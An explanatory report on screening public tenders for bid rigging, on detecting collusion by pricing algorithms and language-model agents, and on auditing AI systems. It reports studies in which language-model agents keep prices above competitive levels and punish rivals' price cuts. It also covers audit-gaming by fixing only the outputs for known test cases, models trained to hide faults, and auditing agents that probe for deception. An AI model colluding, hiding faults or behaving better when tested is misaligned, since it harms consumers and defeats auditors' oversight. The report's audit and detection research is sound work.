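An official who handles one contract can't see these patterns, especially if the cartel sells to many public bodies. Competition authorities have therefore relied mostly on whistleblowers, complaints and confessions, and research cited by the CMA suggests they discover fewer than one cartel in five. A screen is a statistical test that marks data as suspicious but doesn't prove wrongdoing. Structural screens look for markets where collusion would be easy, such as those with few suppliers and a standard product. The German railway company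 uses them on its own purchases, according to *On suspicious tracks* (2023). Behavioural screens examine the bids themselves. Brazil's audit office runs daily checks on tenders, but these mostly search for unfair clauses and banned suppliers.

### Two screens and a worked example

The best-known screen is the coefficient of variation, which measures how widely the bids in a tender are spread:

CV = s / m

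where s is the standard deviation of the bids and m is their average. Another screen, the relative distance, compares the winner's lead with the spread of the losing bids:

RD = (b₂ − b₁) / s_L

where b₁ is the lowest bid, b₂ is the second lowest, and s_L is the standard deviation of all the bids except the lowest.

| Bids | Average | CV | RD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 102, 103 | 101.5 | 1.3% | 1.0 |
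| 88, 97, 105, 116 | 101.5 | 11.7% | 0.9 |
| 100, 108, 109, 110 | 106.75 | 4.3% | 8.0 |

The bids in the top row are suspiciously close together. Four firms with different staff, machinery and order books would rarely price a complicated job within 3% of each other. The relative distance misses this row because the winner's lead is no larger than the gaps between the losers. It flags the bottom row, where the losing bids are bunched well above the winner, as they would be if the winner had told its rivals to bid 8% to 10% higher.

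Neither pattern proves collusion. Four honest firms might submit similar bids because they buy most of their materials from the same wholesaler, or because they all bid just under a budget that the buyer has published. An efficient firm might beat three similar rivals by a wide margin. A cartel that knows the formulas can also spread out its cover bids to avoid detection.

### Learning from known cartels

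Thresholds for these screens are hard to set because the normal spread of bids differs between markets, even within one country. In 2019 the economists Huber and Imhof trained software on known cartels to combine many screens. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) explains that they used lasso, a form of regression that drops unhelpful variables, and an average of several other methods, including decision trees and neural networks. The software was right in 84% of cases.

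The cartels studied were complete, meaning every bidder took part. When some bidders are outsiders, accuracy falls to between 61% and 77%. If two outsiders bid 88 and 116 against the cartel's 100, 101, 102 and 103, the coefficient of variation rises from 1.3% to 8.8%, and the tender looks normal. One remedy is to calculate the screens for every possible subgroup of bidders, which would pick out the four cartel bids. In tests, this added 4 or 5 percentage points of accuracy. But six bidders form 15 groups of four, and ten bidders form 210, so an honest tender with more bidders is more likely to contain a group of close bids by chance.

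Newer methods also use the links between tenders. Imhof and colleagues built a network of tenders, each described by its screens, in which a tender's rating also depends on similar tenders. They measure similarity by dividing the number of bidders that two tenders share by the total number of different bidders across the two. If firms A, B, C and D bid for one contract and A, B, C and E bid for another, the similarity is 3/5. Links weaken as the time between tenders grows. A cartel that fails to agree on one contract may still stand out because of the others.

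They tested the method by training it on all but one market and using it to classify the tenders in the remaining one. Across four Swiss markets and four in the Japanese region of Okinawa, it classified 91% correctly on average, against 76% for the older approach. When they added markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden, the average fell to 84%, and accuracy was lowest in the new markets. The table shows some results from the larger set.

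| Market left out of training | Accuracy | Rigged tenders caught | Competitive tenders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, market B | 95% | 93% | 1% |
| Okinawa, market B | 98% | 99% | 4% |
| Finland | 73% | 82% | 32% |
| Sweden | 71% | 71% | 28% |
| Brazil | 69% | 50% | 22% |

*Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* (2021) describes an earlier method by Huber and Imhof that used image-recognition software to classify plots of one firm's bids against its rivals'. Its accuracy also fell from 95% within a country to 84% across countries. The drop matters for authorities with few cartel cases of their own to learn from. Catalonia's competition authority, for example, trained its neural network on cartels from Switzerland, Italy and Japan, according to *Computational Antitrust*, a summary of reports by 25 authorities.

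The method would work less well in practice than even the good results suggest. About 60% of the tenders in the Swiss and Okinawan markets were rigged, a far higher share than an authority would expect in ordinary purchasing. If 2% of 10,000 tenders were rigged, a model with the Finnish error rates would catch 164 of the 200 rigged tenders but also flag about 3,100 honest ones, so only one flag in 20 would be right. The researchers also picked the model settings that gave the best average on the test markets. An authority screening a new market wouldn't know which settings to choose, and other settings gave averages as low as 79% in the tests.

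Some cartels hardly affect the bids that firms do submit. The network method performed poorly on school milk contracts in Ohio, where most tenders drew only three bids and cartel members often avoided bidding against each other. In California's road-paving market, where nobody has found a cartel, it classified 94% to 99% of tenders as competitive. This suggests that the method raises few false alarms, provided that the market really has no cartel.

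### Cases that began with a screen

For *Computational Antitrust Worldwide*, the fifth report on competition authorities' software from Stanford University's computational antitrust project, Schrepel and Ribera Martinez (2026) asked 30 authorities what their tools had let them do that they couldn't have done otherwise. Some named a case they would not have opened without the tools, and others said they could now examine a wider range of conduct. Authorities have also begun to report precision and false-positive rates, which they almost never did in earlier editions. The authorities are judging their own tools, but outsiders can at least compare the tools by their error rates.

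The CMA's review of practice abroad, which draws partly on the Stanford report, describes several cases in which screens played a part. In 2018 Brazil's competition authority opened an investigation into 14 companies and more than 500 firefighting tenders because of information from its software, Cérebro ("brain"). The software looks for bid rotation, cover bids, stable market shares, and wording and file data shared by supposed rivals' documents. In 2025 the authority used it in a case against 16 companies and 15 individuals over engineering contracts worth an estimated $2.2bn. Opening proceedings doesn't establish guilt, but in Switzerland a screen led to an investigation that ended in sanctions.

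South Korea has screened tenders since 2006, and its system now collects data from 1,042 public bodies. Over the past eight years it has helped identify 10 cases. That is few for a system of this size, although the threat of detection may have deterred other cartels.

Spain's authority reports that its tool, BRAVA, classifies at least 90% of bids correctly. McCann FitzGerald's *Levelling the playing field* quotes the authority's president as saying in February 2026 that it had used BRAVA in cases that ended in sanctions, though BRAVA may not have started those cases. The authority is now developing an AI agent, ATENEA, to interpret BRAVA's flags. This fits a wider change described in the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *Fifth Computational Antitrust Report, launch conference in Paris* (2026), with language models moving from office tasks into case work.

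Screening for bid rigging is the most common specific use of software in the 25 authorities' reports, partly because tenders produce tidy data. *Computational Antitrust* warns that authorities may pursue the violations their software can find and neglect equally harmful ones that are harder to count.

### The UK's losses and its missing data

The CMA estimates that bid rigging costs UK taxpayers between £1bn and £3.5bn a year. It assumes that suppliers rig between 2% and 5% of the £400bn that public bodies spend with private firms, and that rigging raises prices by 20%. At 2%, the rigged contracts cost £8bn and would have cost about £6.7bn without the increase, a difference of £1.3bn. At 5%, the difference is £3.3bn.

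Nobody has measured the 2% or the 5%. The CMA calls both figures conservative, partly because a study of 3.3 million contracts in seven European countries found patterns associated with collusion in about a third of them. But those patterns can have innocent causes. If 5% of contracts in those countries were rigged, at least 85% of the suspicious ones would not be. The CMA also applies its percentages to all £400bn, although it acknowledges that some of that spending involves no competition. If only two-thirds of the spending involved competition, the estimate would be roughly £0.9bn to £2.2bn.

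The CMA has built its own software, the Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool (BRIT), and has tried it with the government departments for education, justice, and work and pensions. Cardell (2026), the CMA's chief executive, says in the blog post *Rigged bids, real costs* that the pilots are producing promising leads. Neither the post nor the policy paper of the same title gives BRIT's error rates.

Its main handicap is that the UK publishes who won a contract but doesn't centrally collect the losing bids. Without them, the CMA would see only the 100 in the first row of the example and the 88 in the second, and could calculate neither screen. Departments don't always store losing bids in a form that software can read, and the CMA has to negotiate with each department separately. The CMA wants the government to require public bodies to keep all bids in a machine-readable form. Spain, Portugal, South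 Korea and Brazil already require this, and Germany and Ireland are preparing laws to give their authorities access to procurement data.

Award records can still help investigators decide where to start. Genicolo-Martins used them to rank suspicious cases, which cut the detailed bid data that investigators would need by 83%. The remaining 17% included 131 of the 193 firms that had bid alongside a cartel and were identified in official rulings. The method would have missed the other 62, so it can save work but can't replace data on losing bids.

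### Criticism of the earlier British tool

The CMA had tried screening before, in 2017, when it offered officials free software to check their own tenders in *Worried about bid rigging in the public sector*. It had developed the software with the data firm Spend Network. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, attacked the tool in a 2019 article whose title likened it to cheating at solitaire to sell fool's gold. He argued that the UK lacked the procurement data that reliable screening needs, so the tool could not work as well as advertised.

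BRIT addresses part of this criticism. The CMA's specialists run it on a department's records, so an official with a handful of tenders no longer has to interpret the results alone. The CMA also keeps its methods confidential, whereas a cartel could have tested its planned bids on software that was free to use. But the objection about data still applies, and the CMA now makes much the same point. The CMA proposes to publish the number of leads, investigations and proven savings, which would show whether BRIT does better without revealing how it works to cartels.

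### From a flag to evidence

A flagged tender gives investigators a reason to look further. They can check whether the same firms bid together elsewhere, whether the pattern began or ended suddenly, and whether shared suppliers or a published budget explain it. They also have to keep their suspicions quiet. The CMA asks officials not to raise concerns with suppliers, because a warned cartel can destroy its records.

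The next step is often a dawn raid, an unannounced search of firms' premises, which authorities can justify only with a specific suspicion about identifiable firms. Imhof and colleagues point out that a test showing only that a whole market looks collusive rarely meets that standard. A method that flags individual tenders gives investigators the names of the bidders and the area where they operate.

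The search can then provide proof that the firms agreed, which the statistics can't. In the British demolition case, the CMA had emails, text messages and a notebook that listed contractors beside the sums they owed each other for rigged bids. Cartels can make their prices look more natural by giving each member different instructions for each tender, but those instructions may leave more messages for investigators to find.

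## Detecting collusion between pricing algorithms

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software holds prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between people. The software can do this without sending messages, because it needs only rivals' prices, whereas the demolition firms in the British bid-rigging case left emails, text messages and a notebook for investigators to find.

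By 2015, more than a third of vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Some companies now use generative AI to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, updated August 2026) mentions Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

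### How software learns to keep prices high

Suppose two rival shops each earn £40 a day if both charge a high price, and £20 if both charge the competitive price. A shop that undercuts the other earns £60 that day by taking its customers. If both then charge the competitive price for two days before returning to the high price, the undercutter earns £60 + £20 + £20 = £100 over the three days, instead of the £120 it would have earned by keeping its price high. The price cut doesn't pay, so both shops keep their prices high without discussing it. Software makes this easier to sustain, because if a rival reacts within minutes, the undercutter gets only minutes of extra sales.

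High prices alone don't prove collusion. Badly trained software may overcharge because it never learned that a lower price earns more. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that pricing algorithms punish a rival for cutting its price. The algorithms they studied used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error.

A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, such as the two prices that the firms charged in the last round, and each column is a price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program updates the cell it has just used:

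new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much it values future profit. If α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old value is 700, the profit is 40 and the best value in the next situation is 800, the new value is 0.85 × 700 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.95 × 800) = 715. The program usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one to learn.

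Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment. The pricing programs had no instructions to collude, no way to communicate and no prior knowledge of the market. They typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial.

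The usual measure is the collusion index:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means that the firms earn the competitive profit, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopolist who owned them all. If the competitive profit is 20, the monopoly profit is 40 and the firms earn 36, the index is 0.8. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) reran the Q-learning experiment in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* and got an average index of 0.65 when δ was 0.95, but 0.20 when δ was 0.1. This fits the example of the two shops, since a threat of low profits tomorrow deters only a program that values tomorrow's profits.

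### Language models as price setters

The Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. At one price change an hour, 200,000 rounds would take almost 23 years, although the programs began to raise prices much earlier. Language models avoid this delay because they are trained before firms use them.

Fish and colleagues put two language-model agents in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Both agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions added that the agent should not undermine profitability (the profit wording), and the other added that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales (the undercutting wording).

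In 21 runs of each version with GPT-4, both wordings led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The average price was 1.69 with the undercutting wording and substantially higher with the profit wording, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit wording with GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives an index of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 therefore still colluded, but less than GPT-4 had.

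To find out why the agents set high prices, Fish and colleagues reset old runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 0.04 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. These changes are small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92, so concern about price wars explains only part of the high prices.

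The agents also punished price cuts, though mildly. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit wording cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round and kept part of that cut in later rounds. With the undercutting wording, the response was about a fifth as large.

In experiments, agents have also avoided competing by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that language-model firms with memory can do this without communicating directly, each specialising in different products. It also describes a risk that platforms and sellers will separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

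Human sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, so they are the relevant comparison for pricing algorithms. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), people set prices in the same simulated market as the software. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as more firms used algorithms. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

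### Petrol stations and rents

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes came around the time the software spread.

Fuel stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, the gap between price and cost. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station, to estimate the software's effect. They found that margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted.

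This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. An earlier working-paper version by Assad reported a 28% increase in margins in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. The data doesn't show how the software kept margins high, or that any stations made an agreement.

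Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite a 2026 study by Calder-Wang and Kim that links American landlords' use of the same pricing software to higher rents during economic recoveries. The software may have helped landlords coordinate, or it may have detected rising demand sooner than building managers did.

### What prices alone can reveal

An authority that can see only posted prices can look for sudden changes, as Assad and colleagues did, or apply screens like those used for tenders. It can't calculate the collusion index, because it doesn't know what the firms would earn under competition or monopoly. That depends on their costs and on how customers respond to prices.

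Successful collusion also leaves little evidence. If two shops both charge £3 for a year because each shop's pricing program would punish the other for cutting its price, neither cuts and no punishment appears in the data. Their price records would look the same if both shops simply had high costs. If rivals' agents run on the same underlying model, they may also coordinate in ways that keep prices at normal-looking levels, and tests of price levels would miss this.

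One proposed shortcut is to check whether a firm's software uses rivals' past prices as an input. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* warns that this may not be enough, because algorithms can learn to sustain high prices by punishing their own price cuts.

### Auditing a firm's own data

With a firm's records, an authority can test whether the firm is passing up profit. The audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) is based on regret. For each price the firm charged, the auditor calculates how much more the firm would have earned by replacing that price with another every time it was charged, with its rivals' prices unchanged. Regret is the largest average gain per round from such replacements.

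A competing firm charges the most profitable price given its rivals' prices, so its regret is close to zero. A colluding firm holds back from a profitable price cut, so its regret is high. Suppose a bakery sells 50 loaves a day at £3 each, and each loaf costs £1 to make. If it would sell 65 at £2.80, it could earn £117 a day instead of £100, so its regret is £17 a day.

The auditor needs to know the bakery's costs, and the bakery has a reason to exaggerate them.

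| Cost per loaf the bakery claims | Profit at £3 | Profit at £2.80 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.00 | £100 | £117 | £17 |
| £2.00 | £50 | £52 | £2 |
| £2.20 | £40 | £39 | £0 |

Hartline and colleagues give a firm the benefit of the doubt by using whichever plausible cost makes its regret smallest. If the auditor considers any cost from £1 to £2.50 a loaf plausible, the bakery passes. If the auditor can establish that a loaf costs at most £1.50, the bakery's lowest possible regret is £9.50 and it fails. The sequel, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), confirmed the problem in simulations. Q-learning software that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the auditor knew the firm's costs precisely, but passed when the accepted range extended far above them.

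The audit tests each price separately because an overall comparison can hide collusion. In one example, a seller recognises customers with little to spend and charges them 0.30, but matches its rival's price of 0.66 for everyone else. The seller would not earn more by charging all customers the same price, so it passes a test that considers only that alternative. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and the price-by-price audit detects this.

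The auditor also has to know how many loaves the bakery would have sold at £2.80. The 2024 audit requires the software to give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every round, and to record those chances along with its prices and sales. A shop that insists on prices ending in 99p would fail. The 2025 version lets firms avoid some prices. Where this leaves gaps in the data, the audit uses the highest regret consistent with the data it has.

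A regret audit doesn't require source code or information about rivals' strategies. It also allows prices to move together for innocent reasons, such as hotels charging more on busy weekdays. But it can't distinguish collusion from incompetence, so a shop whose software prices badly would also fail. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are available, and firms can adapt them to collect the necessary data at little cost. It is reasonable to expect this of a supermarket chain, but a corner shop may not know how its software works.

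### Mapping the pricing policy

An authority with access to the software itself can find out how it would respond to price cuts that never happened. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose freezing the software of two rival firms and recording what each program would charge after every possible pair of prices. Drawing an arrow from each pair to the pair that would follow produces what they call a strategy graph.

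Suppose two firms can each charge a low, middle or high price, which makes nine pairs of prices. If the firms compete, all nine pairs may lead to low-low in the next round. In one example of collusion, high-high leads back to itself, low-low leads to high-high, and the other seven pairs lead to low-low. If either firm cuts its price from high-high, both charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price.

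Two features of the graph capture this pattern. Collusive graphs tend to have a bottleneck (a punishment state that most paths pass through) and few arrows that lead directly to the final outcome. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, the collusion index had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the bottleneck and −0.67 with the number of direct arrows, so each measure accounts for a little under half of the variation in the index. An auditor can calculate both measures without information on costs, demand or actual prices.

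The method misses punishment that never ends. If each program would respond to a price cut by charging the low price forever, most arrows lead to low-low and the graph looks competitive, even if both firms are charging the high price. Of the 28 stable pairs of strategies that looked competitive in the three-price market, 27 contained a threat of this kind. Programs that learned their strategies rarely adopted such threats.

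Real software may also be too complex for an auditor to check how it responds to every situation. If three firms each choose from 100 prices and remember two rounds, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible histories. The language-model agents in the Fish experiment had access to 100 rounds of history and their own notes, so an auditor could test only a sample of situations. The auditor must also verify that the frozen program is the one the firm uses. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars cheated on emissions tests, as a warning that software can behave better during a test than in normal use.

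Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer the graph as a screen to guide further investigation. They don't provide a threshold for suspicion, and a bottleneck can have an innocent cause, such as an operational constraint.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language-model agents write out reasoning before they set a price, which seems to make it easier to catch them colluding. Lee and Park (2026) tested this in *Faithful yet Collusive*, using nine models in the same kind of simulated market. They compared the causes each agent gave for its prices, such as a rival's price or its own sales, with the causes that statistical tests found in its behaviour. The table gives results for some of the models. A match of 1 means the two sets of causes are identical.

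| Model | Index, two sellers | Index, three sellers | Match between stated and actual causes, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

GPT-5 described the causes of its prices more accurately than the other models did, but it still kept them above the competitive level. Across the models, accurate reasoning was not significantly related to collusion. An authority that investigated only agents with unreliable explanations would therefore miss GPT-5.

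The two Claude models did state cooperative intentions in their reasoning and then priced cooperatively, so a reader looking for such statements could have caught them. Lee and Park conclude that authorities can't rely only on reading agents' reasoning and must still audit prices. Their evidence is limited to identical firms in a simulated market, with six runs per model in the three-seller test, and they classified intentions using word lists.

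Asking a model directly is even less reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it answered no.

### The need for an agreement

Even a correct finding of algorithmic collusion may not show that anyone broke the law. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, targets agreements between competitors, and courts now generally require evidence of an express one. Firms that keep prices high only by anticipating each other's reactions engage in tacit collusion, which the Supreme Court said in 1993 is not in itself unlawful. One reason is that a judge can hardly order a firm to ignore how competitors will react to its prices. Courts can infer an agreement from parallel prices, but only with further evidence that the firms didn't act independently.

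If two firms' separate pricing programs learned to punish price cuts, there would probably be no agreement to prosecute. The best-known case avoided this problem because the firms shared software. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that landlords used the program to share confidential information and align their rents.

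The US Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data when its software recommends rents, to train its models on that data only once it is at least 12 months old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The terms restrict which data the software uses but not the rents it recommends, and they would not stop separate programs used by different landlords from learning to follow one another's advertised rents.

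States and cities have gone further. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, bars firms from using shared pricing algorithms that draw on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices those algorithms recommend. The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York has banned software that coordinates rents between landlords. In January 2026 Morgan Lewis' *Antitrust & Competition Outlook for 2026* reported that enforcement on algorithmic pricing was expanding beyond the federal level.

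San Francisco banned all use of algorithms to set rents. Such a ban is easy to enforce because the city doesn't have to prove any effect on rents, but Hartline and colleagues point out that it also excludes software that would increase competition. They suggest instead requiring every pricing algorithm to pass the regret audit. The authority would then examine individual cases only to decide which claimed costs were reasonable. This rule could apply to separate programs that collude without an agreement, which laws aimed at shared software do not clearly cover.

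Prosecutors are already pressing firms to understand their software. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the Justice Department, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But a firm can fully understand its software and still benefit from tacit collusion that the law permits.

### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

Changing the instructions is the easiest remedy, and wording mattered in the experiments, but its effects are hard to predict. In economic theory, firms that care less about future profits should collude less, so Fish and colleagues took the prompt with the undercutting wording and added an instruction to prefer earlier profits. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often.

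Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with stronger measures, using the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same two wordings. The warning told the agents that someone was monitoring the market. In another test, a simulated regulator deducted expected damages from each firm's profit:

profit after penalty = profit − φ × X

Here φ is the chance of detection, which rises with the market price, and X is the overcharge the firm has built up so far. The agents had access only to their reduced profits, not the formula. A final test added a third seller that set random prices around the competitive level. Garra calculates the collusion index from prices instead of profits.

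| Measure | Average price, profit wording | Index, profit wording | Index, undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the profit wording, the damages almost eliminated collusion, although they took only about 5% of the firms' gross profit in the last 50 rounds. The third seller had a larger effect. A regulator usually can't create a new competitor, but it can make entry easier or block a merger that would reduce three sellers to two.

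Each figure comes from only seven runs with one model, so small differences may be due to chance. A more serious limitation is that the simulated regulator knew the competitive price exactly. If a real authority estimated it at 1.60 when the true figure was 1.47, firms could charge almost 9% too much without paying anything. If it estimated 1.35, it would penalise firms that were competing. The authority would also need a law that allowed it to collect damages without proof of an agreement.

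### How serious the danger is

Sceptics argue that collusion between algorithms is fragile. Hartline and colleagues cite research that attributes some of the high prices in simulations to programs that explored too few alternatives, and a critique that found the Q-learning evidence insufficient to show that such programs systematically learn to collude. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that collusion broke down when they paired programs that had trained with different rivals. The average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14 because each program had adapted to one particular opponent. Real firms often face new competitors and update their software.

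The experiments with language models also support the sceptics. In Lee and Park's simulated markets, the collusion index of GPT-5 and the two Claude models fell by at least half when a third seller joined, and several of the smaller models charged less than the competitive price. Fish and colleagues also paired an agent given the profit wording with one given the undercutting wording. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the undercutting wording earned more, so a firm that notices this has a reason to compete harder.

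These points are reasons not to assume that algorithms will collude everywhere. They don't explain why margins at German petrol stations rose only where every local competitor had adopted the software. The simulations may also understate the risk, because their agents could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

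Authorities would therefore do best to start with markets that have two or three sellers, visible prices and pricing software at every firm. Requiring those firms to keep records of their prices, sales and costs would cost much less than banning pricing software, and a regret audit is impossible without such records. If the sceptics are right, most firms would pass the audit.

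## Auditing the AI systems that firms and agencies run

An auditor needs a firm's sales records to calculate its regret, and its pricing software to draw a strategy graph. Audits of other AI systems also depend on access. If a lender lets a regulator send test applications to its credit model, the regulator can find out which kinds of applicants the model refuses, but the tests won't show whether the lender knew about a fault and used the model anyway.

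### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The table applies them to the lender.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Submit applications and record the answers | How the model treats the cases the auditor tried |
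| Some internal data (grey-box) | Also see, for example, how probable the model rated each answer | How close a decision was |
| Model internals (white-box) | Read the model's inner calculations and retrain it | What information the model uses and which abilities it hides |
| Logs, documents and training data (outside-the-box) | Read past decisions, code, data and the lender's own tests | Where a fault came from and what the lender knew |

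Casper and colleagues argue that output-only access, which most outside auditors of leading models had at the time, is not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Even a credit model with 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million possible combinations of answers, and a language model accepts almost any text. The auditor also can't tell whether an output came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer that knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

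Access to a model's internals lets an auditor search for faults more efficiently. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few new examples, which can bring back a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove.

Examining a model's internal calculations can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If the auditor sees only the chatbot's outputs, they can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. Access to the internal calculations lets them train a simple program to guess each user's politics from those calculations. If the program does no better than chance, the chatbot probably doesn't encode the information it would need to pander.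 This evidence is weaker if the program itself is poor, and methods for reading large models are still imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Such access works with any kind of model, exposes fewer trade secrets, and lets auditors test the system itself instead of relying on a description of it. Casper and colleagues think auditors can have deeper access without leaks. A developer can run an auditor's tests on its own servers, without handing over a copy of the model, or invite auditors to work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. But developers have strong reasons to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it.

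### Testing a lender for discrimination

An auditor can learn a lot from a system's outputs alone when the question is narrow. To test a lending system for racial discrimination, for example, the auditor writes realistic loan applications and copies each one, changing only the first name to suggest a different ethnic group. The auditor then submits both versions and compares the approval rates.

The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

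n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does.

| Approval rates | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | about 290 |
| 30% and 27% | about 3,550 |
| 30% and 29% | about 32,600 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. At ten minutes per form, a person would need almost 1,200 hours to fill in the 7,100 applications for the middle row. A program could submit them in an afternoon if the lender allowed it.

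The formula treats the groups as unrelated people, so it overstates the sample needed when applications are matched in pairs with the same income and debts. If only the first version is approved in 4% of pairs and only the second in 1%, the gap is again 3 points, but about 430 pairs are enough to detect it.

When tests are easy to run, it is also easy to find gaps that mean nothing. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons of groups that the lender treats equally has a 64% chance of finding at least one gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The auditor should therefore repeat any suspicious comparison with fresh applications. The auditor should also decide in advance how large a gap matters, because with a million cases even a trivial one will be statistically significant.

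Matched applications can miss indirect discrimination. If a lender's model refuses people from certain neighbourhoods, and one ethnic group mostly lives there, both versions of an application get the same answer because they have the same address. The auditor would need the lender's records of real applicants to find the gap. Researchers found the racial gap in American tax audits through the IRS's own records. However, real applicants also differ in income and debt, so a gap in the records needs further investigation.

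### AI agents that audit other models

A chatbot or AI agent can misbehave in more ways than a credit model can, and the misbehavior often appears only after a long exchange. Testers therefore use other AI agents to question it. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Petri, a free tool for this.

A researcher gives Petri an instruction in ordinary language, such as to find out whether a model would hide a loss from its manager. An auditor agent makes a plan and simulates a workplace, playing the manager and inventing the contents of files that the model opens. It asks follow-up questions and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the conversation for qualities such as deception, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts. Anthropic tested 14 models this way, using 111 instructions.

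To measure how well such agents work, researchers train a model to have a hidden fault and check whether the agent finds it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that the company tested this way in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and was then trained not to confess it.

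| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: one agent looks for a hidden goal | Succeeded in 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic: many agents look, and another combines their findings | 42% |
| Anthropic: agent looks for any worrying behaviour | Found 7 of 10 |
| Anthropic: agent builds a test for a named behaviour | Test worked in 88% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: agent uses ordinary chat | 35.5% |
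| Sheshadri and colleagues: agent uses the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: hardest models, average of all tools | 22.2% |

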